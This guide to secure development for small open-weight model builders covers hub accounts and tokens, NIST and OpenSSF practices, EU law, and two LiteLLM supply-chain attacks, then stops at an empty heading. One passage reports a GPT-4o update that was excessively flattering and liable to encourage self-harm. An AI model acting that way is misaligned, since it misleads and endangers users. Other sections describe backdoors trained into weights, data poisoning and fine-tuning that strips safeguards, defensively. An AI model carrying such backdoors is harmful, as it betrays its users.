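# Secure development for open-source AI builders: the practices, the tools and how to spread them

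## Who builds open models and what can go wrong

A modern AI model is stored as a set of large files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually, and together they determine the model's output for any input. A language model with 8 billion weights (or parameters) takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes, or 16 bits, per weight. That fits on a laptop's drive, and anyone who has the files and a good enough graphics card can run the model without going through the company that trained it.

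Very few people train an open model from scratch. A builder is a person or group that trains, fine-tunes or repackages a model and publishes it. Builders usually start with someone else's model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They then upload the result to a model hub, a site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face in the United States or ModelScope in China.

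Most models on a hub are not open source, although people tend to call them that. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with the code and data information that others need to study, change and share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example of models that are open-weight but not open-source, because their licence is restrictive and they come with code for running them but not for training them. An analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its standard definition.

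The missing data matters for security too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* that people who receive weights and training code, but no account of the data, have only a limited ability to understand a model or to find and fix its weaknesses. A builder who starts from an open-weight model inherits this limitation and passes it on to anyone who receives the resulting model.

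Security means protecting the model, its files and its users' machines from attackers, for instance from a password stealer hidden in the model's repository. Safety means preventing harm from what the model itself says, does or makes possible, so a model with no malware in its files still fails on safety if it explains how to make a nerve agent. CISA makes a related distinction based on the intent of the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model. Some deployers want to cause harm, for instance by making fake intimate images of real people, while others want to avoid it, such as a utility whose model has an exploitable flaw. CISA expects builders to achieve more for deployers who want to avoid harm, because they will leave the protections switched on.

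The running example is a fictional team of three part-time developers with $5,000 and no security specialist. They download an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tune it and publish the result on Hugging Face. The people behind thousands of real accounts do much the same work.

### The builders

Hugging Face grows so fast that any count of its models is soon out of date. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) gives a figure of around 2.1 million models in January 2026. Hugging Face's own summer survey gave a higher figure of 2.43 million for the start of the year and 2.96 million for the end of July, according to the Chinese news article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026). The company's autumn report of 30 November 2026 gave more than 3 million, according to *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (IT之家, 2026). At about the same time, a security researcher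 named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

Most of these models have almost no users. In the summer survey, 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), put the share below 200 at only about half. Growth cannot explain the jump, because even if every model added between the surveys had stayed under 200, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The two surveys probably counted differently, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but on either figure many builders publish models that few people use.

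Hugging Face reports that companies' models fell from around 70% of downloads on its hub before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while models from developers with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads are a crude way to count users, since automated build systems fetch the same small models repeatedly. Still, unpaid individuals now supply a large part of the models that others run.

Many of these hobbyists convert models that others trained, for example by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This work can have more influence than it seems to. Constellation Research, quoting the summer survey, lists Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions, as the third-largest source of derived models on the hub, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google. A hobbyist typically has no budget, has no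 colleague to check uploads, and can respond to fault reports only in their spare time.

University groups understand training well, but their funding is tied to individual projects and their students graduate. Often nobody is responsible for maintaining a model or dataset after the paper is published, even if it becomes popular. IT之家 reported that one robotics dataset from Peking University was downloaded more than 900,000 times in thirty days.

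Non-profit and public laboratories are the main source of fully open releases. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists EleutherAI, whose sixteen Pythia models came out in 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), LLM360 and the Swiss national initiative behind the Apertus models. These laboratories have permanent researchers but rely on others for computing infrastructure. The Swiss consortium trained its models on public supercomputers, and Ai2 depends on Hugging Face for nearly two petabytes of storage. Mozilla describes a smaller builder, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

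Start-ups have engineers and some money but little time. Interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a young company that spends a month on checks misses much of that period. Large companies have the security staff that others lack. They also publish many models. Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer survey.

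The hypothetical team belongs with the hobbyists and the smallest start-ups. Its 5,000 dollars is enough to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model but far too little to train one from scratch. The team also has to pay for security from that budget and work on it during the same evenings.

### From data to download

The team's model is at risk before training begins. Each developer has a hub account and access tokens, the strings of characters that let a program upload files in the developer's name. Someone who steals a token can replace the team's files, and people who download the replacements will see a name they trust. Siddiq and colleagues include account hijacking among their three attack scenarios and note that a good reputation helps the attacker because it makes users less careful. Developers with little security training also sometimes expose credentials by leaving them in code they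 publish.

A training run also loads many software packages written by strangers, and each runs with the developer's own permissions. One of them may be a poisoned dependency, a package into which someone has slipped harmful code. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes files in transit, at a mirror site or in the local folder where the hub's software keeps its downloads. The original repository stays clean, so checking it won't reveal the change.

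The base model may itself be malicious. In a malicious fork, an attacker copies a good model, adds harmful code to the Python files that some models need to load, and uploads the result as an improved version. Researchers find such models on hubs. A subtler attacker would leave the code alone and train a backdoor into the weights, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, across several countries, and that any one participant can introduce something harmful. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, and that models at least two modifications away from the original accounted for 7%.

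Attackers can also compromise a model through its fine-tuning data. If the team gathers text from the web or a public dataset, someone may have planted examples there that teach the model a hidden response, which is known as data poisoning. Fine-tuning can also do damage without an attacker. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless material brought out harmful behaviour in previously fairly safe models. Three developers who train only on polite, useful questions and answers could therefore unknowingly publish a model with weaker safeguards than the one they downloaded.

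Some of the danger comes from knowledge already in the base model. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and largest round of training, and later attempts to remove specific knowledge have mostly worked poorly. How much this matters depends on how capable the model is. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year; Mozilla's September 2026 estimate is about 4.4 months. Both figures describe the strongest open models. An 8-billion-parameter model is far less capable, so the team's exposure is smaller, though its model still inherits whatever knowledge the base model's maker left in.

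Once a model is public, others can forge it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a forgery of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the company found in May 2026. The repository copied the original's description almost word for word and included a script that fetched password-stealing software. It reached the hub's trending list with 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, though the researchers thought that number was almost certainly inflated. Popularity is thus poor evidence that a copy is genuine. Forgery can also lead to the first kind of attack. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the files to replace every stored credential, including cloud tokens. If a developer failed to do so, an attacker could publish a malicious model under that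 developer's name.

The last risk is that faults go unreported. A user might notice that the team's model gives out someone's private details, but not report it because there is no contact address. Meanwhile, other people may have quantized the model or trained it further, and the fault persists in their copies.

### How open release differs

Much of this could also happen to a company that keeps its weights private, but open release changes what the builder can do afterwards. Casper and colleagues describe the differences, three of which shape nearly every decision a small team makes.

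Developers cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluations found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The invented team could delete its repository to make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work. If interest does fade after about six weeks, a correction in the third month will miss most of the people who downloaded the faulty version.

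Users can remove external safeguards. Commercial services commonly surround a model with filters that check its inputs and outputs. The team can publish a filter with its weights, and an honest company that runs the model may welcome it, but anyone else can leave it out. Safeguards trained into the weights are somewhat harder to remove, but tampering, which means changing the released weights, can still strip them out. Thousands of open-weight text models that were fine-tuned to remove their safeguards are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

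The builder also cannot see how people use the model. The maker of a closed model runs it on its own computers, where it can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut off access. The team behind an open model has only a download count, which doesn't show whether a download came from a hospital, a fraudster or a build server that fetches the files every night.

Because of all three, the team releasing an open model has to do most of its checking before uploading it, whereas a company with a closed model can monitor and patch its model after release.

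### What openness gives in return

The example team could not exist without open weights, which let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without paying to train one. This is the most obvious benefit of open weights, and Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists it first.

The security argument for open models is that outsiders can inspect, test and repair what they can download. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. A downloaded version also stays fixed, so a tester who finds a fault in the team's model can hand over the exact version and input, and anyone can reproduce it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* recommends open weights to researchers partly for this stability, because a closed model may change under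 the same name or disappear.

The Linux Foundation goes further and calls openness a security posture. Its best example is an attack on Hugging Face. By its account, the defenders could not get the help they needed from closed models, so they used open ones to analyse the attack and repair the damage. The foundation made this case while announcing that it had joined an alliance with Nvidia and other companies, many of which have a financial stake in open models. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

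Open models are also only partly like open-source software. A programmer can spot a bug by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's 8 billion numbers that way, and CISA says outsiders have much less information to work with when they lack the training data. A large share of models on the hub never reach 200 downloads, so the three developers should assume that no qualified stranger will inspect theirs. They can at least make inspection easier by publishing their own fine-tuning data where licences and privacy allow, even if the maker of the base model has withheld the rest of the training data.

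## Choosing the practices and legal duties that apply to a small team

The three developers work in the evenings and don't have time to address every risk, so they have to choose which practices to adopt. A free list from the US standards institute NIST is a sensible place to start, although some of it is written for organisations with senior managers and approved computing environments. The developers also need to know which duties are law, because they can't weigh those against time and money as they can the other practices.

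### How NIST's profile works

NIST's general guide to writing software securely is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). In July 2024, NIST published a version for AI models, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). NIST calls it a community profile, meaning that it combines the SSDF's practices with additions for one kind of software. NIST wrote the additions in response to a presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but it still lists the profile as final. The profile is voluntary for private developers.

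The profile has four groups of practices:

- **Prepare the Organization (PO)** covers people, tools and the machines on which they work.
- **Protect Software (PS)** deals with theft of and tampering with code, data and weights.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)** is the largest group and runs from risk analysis through checks on data and borrowed components to testing.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV)** covers what happens when someone finds a fault.

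The groups contain 20 practices, divided into 48 tasks: 14 in PO, 6 in PS, 19 in PW and 9 in RV. Each task has a priority, and most also have AI-specific recommendations (things a developer should do), considerations (things to think about doing) or notes. For example, task PW.4.4 covers third-party components and has High priority. Its first two recommendations are to verify the integrity, origin and security of an existing model before using it, and to scan and test the model for malicious content.

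Six of the profile's tasks are not in SSDF 1.1, the framework it builds on. They cover protecting training data, protecting weights, monitoring the development machines, checking data for poisoning, tracking where data came from, and adding adversarial examples to training and test sets. Ten other tasks have no AI-specific additions.

A small team that does only the High-priority tasks will still have a long list. Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks High, 22 Medium and only 5 Low.

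### Its limits and its current status

Booth and colleagues state that the profile is "not a checklist to follow". They expect each organisation to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and to leave out what does not apply. A small team can therefore drop tasks, but choosing which ones takes security knowledge that the team lacks. Booth and colleagues concede that readers may need such expertise to carry out the practices.

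The profile is also limited to cybersecurity. Booth and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for privacy, intellectual property and bias, and they do not cover running a model after release. They do not address safety systematically either, so the developers could complete every task and still publish a model that gives dangerous answers.

Beginners will probably find the lack of examples most frustrating. For poisoned data, the profile lists methods such as anomaly detection and filtering, but it doesn't name a program that does them or give a threshold for discarding suspicious records. NIST was considering adding a column of implementation examples to a later version. For now, it tells readers to use the profile alongside SSDF 1.1, which has examples for software in general.

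NIST published a draft of the next SSDF, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025 and planned to finish it by 31 March 2026. It seems to have missed that date. The project page for NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, last updated on 13 April 2026, still gives version 1.1 as final and lists no update to the AI profile. The page lists an SSDF baseline for open-source software only as an action under consideration. Until NIST publishes something newer, the developers should work from SSDF 1.1 and the 2024 profile.

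The draft adds seven tasks in two new practices. PO.6 covers improving security processes over time, and PS.4 covers reliable updates, preferably controlled by the customer. People who download an open model already have that control, since the model on their machines doesn't change until they fetch a new version.

### Sorting the tasks for three developers

The table below sorts the tasks that matter most to the example team, using the profile's priorities. "Tool" means a free program does most of the task, but someone still has to read the result. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes.

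| Task in the profile | NIST's priority | How to handle it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down security requirements and likely attacks (PO.1.2, PW.1.1) | High | By hand | Fills a page with what needs protecting, who might attack it and which licences and laws apply |
| Separate and protect development machines (PO.5.1) | High | By hand | Trains on a machine that holds no personal files and only the credentials the job needs |
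| Record where the model and data came from (PS.3.2, PW.3.2) | Medium | By hand | Notes the exact version of the base model and the source of each dataset, including any unknown sources |
| Get a review from someone uninvolved in the design (PW.2.1) | High | By hand, in a weaker form | Swaps reviews with another small team, or asks the developer who did least of the design |
| Set a policy for fault reports (RV.1.3) | Medium | By hand | Publishes a contact address and a reply time it can keep |
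| Check the fine-tuning data for poisoning and tampering (PW.3.1) | High | Tool, then by hand | Filters the data with a script and reads a random sample |
| Verify and scan the base model (PW.4.4) | High | Tool | Compares hashes with the publisher's and runs a scanner before loading anything |
| Use a safe file format (PW.6.1) | Low | Tool | Saves the weights in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of them |
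| Test the model for vulnerabilities (PW.8.2) | High | Tool, then by hand | Runs the same tests on the base model and the new one, then reads the worst answers |
| Let users verify the files (PS.2.1) | Medium | Tool | Publishes hashes or a digital signature |
| Keep the weights secret (part of PS.1.3) | High | Drop at release | Restricts access until the upload |
| Log and analyse all inputs and outputs (part of PW.5.1 and RV.1.1) | High | Drop for downloaded copies | Checks traffic only on a demo that it runs itself |

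These rows touch 15 of the 48 tasks, including ten of the 21 High ones. Most of the other 11 High tasks take less work in a team of three. PO.2.1 and PO.2.2 cover roles and training, so the developers can agree who controls the hub account and who answers reports, then read about the attacks they are likely to face. PO.3.1 and PO.3.2 cover choosing tools and keeping them secure. PS.1.1 and PS.1.2 restrict access to code and data to people who need it, which is largely a matter of account settings. PO.1.1, PW.7.2 and PW.8.1 overlap heavily with work already in the table.

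PO.5.3 is harder to meet because it calls for continuous monitoring of the development environment, and three people with day jobs cannot watch a training machine around the clock. They can turn on any new-login alerts their accounts offer and check the list of uploaded files now and then. This is much weaker protection, and the team should say so in its notes, since Booth and colleagues ask developers to document what their secure practices don't cover.

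The last High task, RV.2.2, is to plan a response to vulnerabilities. The profile notes that rebuilding a model takes time and money. A team with 5,000 dollars should therefore keep enough to repeat the fine-tuning. If it spends everything on the first version, it may have no way to correct a fault in the weights.

### Where the profile fits open release badly

Booth and colleagues wrote for both closed and open models, so some of their advice doesn't fit an open-weight release. Under PS.1.1 they recommend allowing only indirect access to weights and suggest considering a ban on all human access, but an open-weight release gives everyone direct access. Under PS.1.3 they limit confidentiality monitoring to closed models and recommend integrity monitoring for all models. Developers of open models should likewise keep monitoring integrity after release. A thief gains nothing by copying a public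 model, but an attacker who can swap the files in the official repository reaches everyone who later downloads them, so hashes, signatures and tight control over who can upload matter as much after release as before.

Secrecy still matters for the training data. Under PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and deciding whether to restrict those models to people who are already allowed to see that data. Developers can't restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so they have to keep sensitive data out of the fine-tuning set.

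Booth and colleagues recommend logging, analysing and validating every input and output in PW.5.1, and make a similar recommendation in RV.1.1. Developers can't do this for downloaded copies because they can't see how those copies are used, and software that secretly sent users' prompts back to them would cause a privacy scandal. They can instead give users an easy way to report problems, which Booth and colleagues also recommend under RV.1.1, but these reports will arrive later and be less complete than a log.

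The review task, PW.2.1, calls for a qualified person who had no part in the design, as well as automated checks. In a team of three, everyone has usually worked on everything. The team could keep one member out of the choice of data and training method to review both later, but it would lose a third of its labour at the design stage. Swapping reviews with another small team takes less labour and brings in reviewers who are less familiar with the work. Neither arrangement guarantees a qualified reviewer, and the automated checks will probably catch more of the routine mistakes.

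The rating for safe file formats is the hardest to defend. Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, which can run code when someone loads the file, and attackers exploit this. Yet safe formats appear only as a consideration under PW.6.1, a Low task. PW.6.1 began in the general SSDF as a task about compilers and build tools, where it may well deserve a low rank, and the AI material probably inherited that rating. For the example team, saving in safetensors takes one setting and removes this type of attack on its users. The developers should treat it as High, and Booth and colleagues invite readers to set their own priorities.

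### A shorter list from the open-source world

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) sets three levels of requirements for projects, including those with a single volunteer. Level 1 is for any project, with or without code and with any number of maintainers or users. Level 2 is for code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of consistent users, and Level 3 is for code projects with a large number of consistent users. OpenSSF's *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026), dated 28 August, lists 64 requirements: 24 at Level 1, 19 more at Level 2 and another 21 at Level 3. OpenSSF's *OSPS Baseline* (2026), a summary sheet from January, gives a total of 41 because it counts controls, which are groups of requirements.

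Level 1 consists mainly of settings and short documents. The project must require a second proof of identity, such as a passkey, before anyone changes something sensitive. It must also keep passwords and tokens out of its repository, list the packages its code directly depends on, explain how to report defects and publish a security contact. The developers could do most of this in a weekend. Level 2 adds, among other things, a unique version number and change log for each release, signed releases, automated tests, a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities and a disclosure policy with a stated response time. The team should start at Level 1 and move up if people begin to use the model regularly, which won't happen for many models on the hub.

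OpenSSF words each requirement in its Baseline so that a project either meets it or doesn't, which makes the Baseline much easier to use than the NIST profile. The two also set different priorities. NIST gives High priority to review by an uninvolved expert, while OpenSSF asks for approval by another person only at Level 3, and that person needn't be an outsider or a security specialist. NIST also gives High priority to threat modelling, the systematic listing of possible attacks. OpenSSF asks for a simpler security assessment at Level 2 and full threat modelling at Level 3. OpenSSF's order suits three part-time developers better, though spending an hour listing likely attacks is worthwhile at any level.

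The Baseline's weakness is that it was designed for ordinary software. None of its 64 requirements deals with training data, backdoors in weights or a model's outputs, so a team could meet all three levels and still publish a poisoned model.

Two of the Level 1 requirements are also hard to meet when releasing a model. The first forbids unreviewable binary files in the version control system, and a 16-gigabyte file of weights seems to be one. The practical answer is probably to apply the rule to the repository that holds the training code and treat the weights as a release from it. The second requires released software to have a licence that meets an accepted definition of open or free software. Developers cannot change a restrictive licence on a base model, such as Llama's, so they should check the licence before choosing the base.

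For the example team, the best combination is Level 1 of the Baseline for accounts and repositories, plus the table's rows on data, the base model and testing. OpenSSF links many of the Baseline's requirements to the SSDF and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but warns that these links are only references and that progress on one framework does not imply progress on another. Passing the Baseline therefore doesn't prove that a builder complies with the law.

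### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) can apply to developers anywhere in the world who place a model on the EU market, even if they give it away. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, which broadly means whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

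Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their providers may skip the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people access, use, change and redistribute the model. The Act does not require the training code, or any details of the training data beyond the public summary. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter because it requires both.

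The exemption has limits that matter more to large developers. It does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models whose licences allow only non-commercial use or cap the number of users, and models that the provider monetises, for instance by charging for access. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

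A fine-tuner mainly needs to know whether it has become a provider itself. According to the same guidelines, it becomes one if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. An 8-billion-parameter base trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.4 × 10²³. If the developers spend all 5,000 dollars renting graphics cards at 2 dollars an hour, they get 2,500 hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per card, that is about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one sixty-seventh of the threshold.

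If the fine-tuner can't find or estimate the original figure for a model of this kind, the guidelines use a threshold of one third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The team would still be at about a ninth of that threshold. A larger company that exceeded the threshold would have to provide documentation and a data summary only for its own changes.

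Given these numbers, the team has no provider duties for the model. The exemption still affects it indirectly, because the maker of an exempt base model doesn't have to provide the documentation that a company building on a closed model could expect. The team's duties may also change if it builds an application. If it builds a public chatbot, it must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. A tool for screening job applicants can fall under the Act's high-risk rules even if it is open source.

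### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements, which include software sold or supplied commercially in the EU. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, who from 11 December 2027 must assess security risks, list the components in their software, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

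The reporting duty starts earlier. Under Articles 14 and 71 of the regulation as adopted, from 11 September 2026 a manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it learns attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines are short:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
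- A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

Free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise falls outside these rules, and contributing code to somebody else's project does not make a person a manufacturer. The example team is outside the Act as long as it gives everything away. Charging for the software, or charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, would bring the team under the Act. The regulation defines software in terms of computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights alone counts, but the scripts and applications around the model do. A builder who plans to earn money should assume that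 the whole package is covered and get legal advice before the first sale.

Open-source software stewards have lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use, as some foundations do. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. On a plain reading of Article 71, these duties begin in December 2027, and stewards face no administrative fines. Three individuals who publish a model under their own names are not stewards, since only a legal person can be one. If they set up a non-profit to maintain a popular model, they should check the definition again.

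The Act can still affect the team through its users. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the outside components in its product, including free ones, so a company that builds the model into a commercial application may ask the developers how they handle security. OpenSSF says its Baseline benefits maintainers by reducing repeated requests of this sort. The developers don't have to answer, but a completed checklist lets them send the same page to everyone who asks.

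### Other binding duties

In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act applies to the example team. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act is also aimed at frontier-scale developers.

The base model's licence is more likely to bind a small team. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to start the model's name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Copyright and data-protection law also apply to fine-tuning data, regardless of team size. The developers should read the licence and check their right to use each dataset before they pay for any training, because a problem found later may force them to start again with a different base model or different data.

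## Securing accounts, training machines and software dependencies

The steps below run roughly from the most protection per hour of work to the least. Logins and tokens come first because an attacker who steals one can replace the team's files. The order is a judgement based on how attackers got in during 2025 and 2026. All the tools are free.

### Logins, tokens and leaked secrets

The developers should start by adding a passkey to every account that can change a release. These accounts are their email, the model hub and GitHub, the site where most open projects keep their code. A passkey is a cryptographic key that is stored on a device or in a password manager and works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture it. Phones and current browsers have passkeys built in. If a site doesn't accept them, an app that generates six-digit codes is the next best option, although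 a fake page can still trick someone into typing the code. Each developer should keep recovery codes on paper, since a lost phone could lock the team out of its model.

Two-factor login doesn't protect access tokens, which let programs connect without anyone logging in. The developers can limit the damage from a stolen token by giving it few permissions and making it expire soon. Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to particular repositories. It urged users to switch to them after a 2024 breach of Spaces, its service for hosting small applications, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*. The example team needs a read-only token for the training machine and a token that can write to one repository. It should create the write token just before the upload and delete it afterwards. Keys for paid AI services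 also need a low spending limit.

Secret scanning looks for keys that developers have left in their code. Gitleaks searches a repository and its history for strings that look like keys, and it can run before each commit, or saved change. GitHub also blocks many recognisable keys from entering public repositories. Both can miss a key with an unusual format. If a key has been public, deleting it from the code isn't enough, because anyone who copied it can use it until the service that issued it cancels it.

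### Packages, build jobs and separate machines

Trusted publishing matters if the team also releases a Python package, such as a small program that loads its model. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI). The older publishing method stores a long-lived PyPI token in the build service, where an attacker can steal it. With trusted publishing, the developer tells PyPI which repository and build job may publish the package. At each release, the build service proves its identity and PyPI issues a token that expires after 15 minutes.

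This still fails if malicious code runs inside the publishing job. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a criminal group that takes tokens from the memory of running GitHub jobs and publishes packages that pass automated trust checks. The publishing job should therefore do nothing except publish.

Pinning packages to exact versions keeps the team from unknowingly installing a new malicious version. A training project names a handful of packages, and each brings in others. The package manager uv records the exact version and hash of all of them in a lock file, and later installs fail if a file doesn't match. Pinning doesn't help a developer who updates the lock file while a malicious version is online. To reduce that risk, the team could set uv to ignore anything published in the past week. Security fixes will then arrive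 a week late too, so the developers should make exceptions for urgent ones.

Automated build jobs are scripts that a service such as GitHub runs when somebody changes or proposes to change the code. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. Techzine's *Supply chain attack via Nx rages on GitHub* traces the attack to a job that didn't check the titles of proposed changes, so it would run any commands an attacker put in a title. The free checker zizmor looks for this kind of mistake in GitHub's job files. Jobs should also have read-only rights by default and hold no secrets when strangers can trigger them. A team of three that uploads its model by hand can delete most of its build jobs.

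Separating machines takes the most time. The example team already rents its graphics cards, so it can train on a rented machine that holds only the read-only token, then erase the machine. It should publish from a laptop that never runs strangers' code. If one laptop has to do everything, Podman can run untrusted code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. A container provides weaker isolation than a separate machine because it shares the core of the operating system, and it protects very little if the developer gives it access to the whole home folder. Separation also limits the damage from a malicious model file.

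### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many AI models through one interface. It has about 23 million downloads a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and it often runs where valuable keys are stored. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

In March the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build jobs. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy's version and that a malicious copy took the stored PyPI token. Pinning a version number might not have been enough, because the attackers had rewritten Trivy's version tags on GitHub to point to their own code, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring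 LiteLLM*. Pinning Trivy to a commit hash would have kept LiteLLM on the original code.

The two malicious versions stayed on PyPI for only about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A user noticed them because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. Even so, researchers later linked an archive of stolen data to almost 2,500 corporate domains. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, were safe because its builders had pinned the packages inside.

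LiteLLM then tightened its release process. It adopted trusted publishing, signed its images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes. The October attackers got past all of this. LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

1. On 27 May a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. The team noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.
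2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental platform for AI agents. There they found a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of the whole organisation and had no limits on its rights.
3. The attacker used it to run build jobs that sent out stored secrets, including the tokens of two more engineers.
4. The attacker tried to change the release repository but couldn't get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protections and made the release job fetch the package from a malicious repository.
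5. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule that week so that it could ship fixes faster.

Cancelling the master key at any time in the four and a half months before the attacker used it would have closed this route. A token limited to proposing code changes, which was all the platform needed, would also have stopped the attack on the release. Passkeys would not have helped. Wang notes that this type of GitHub token skips even the extra identity check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive actions. Trusted publishing and signing didn't help either, because the attacker controlled the process that produced genuine signatures.

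The malicious package stayed on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Many were probably automated. Users with a lock file were safe unless they updated during that time, and waiting a week before installing new releases would have protected them from both the March and October versions. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to the registry. At least two members of the example team should be able to take a release down.

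To contain the attack, LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it knew to be safe, and assumed that all its tokens had been stolen. On users' machines, the malware ran whenever Python started, so even using pip, Python's standard installer, to remove the package would have set it off again. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* reports that LiteLLM advised users to disable the malicious files and the background process first, then reinstall a version from before the attack, preferably in a new environment. Users also had to replace every key the machine could reach and check those accounts for unexpected activity.

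### Break-ins at services that hold builders' keys

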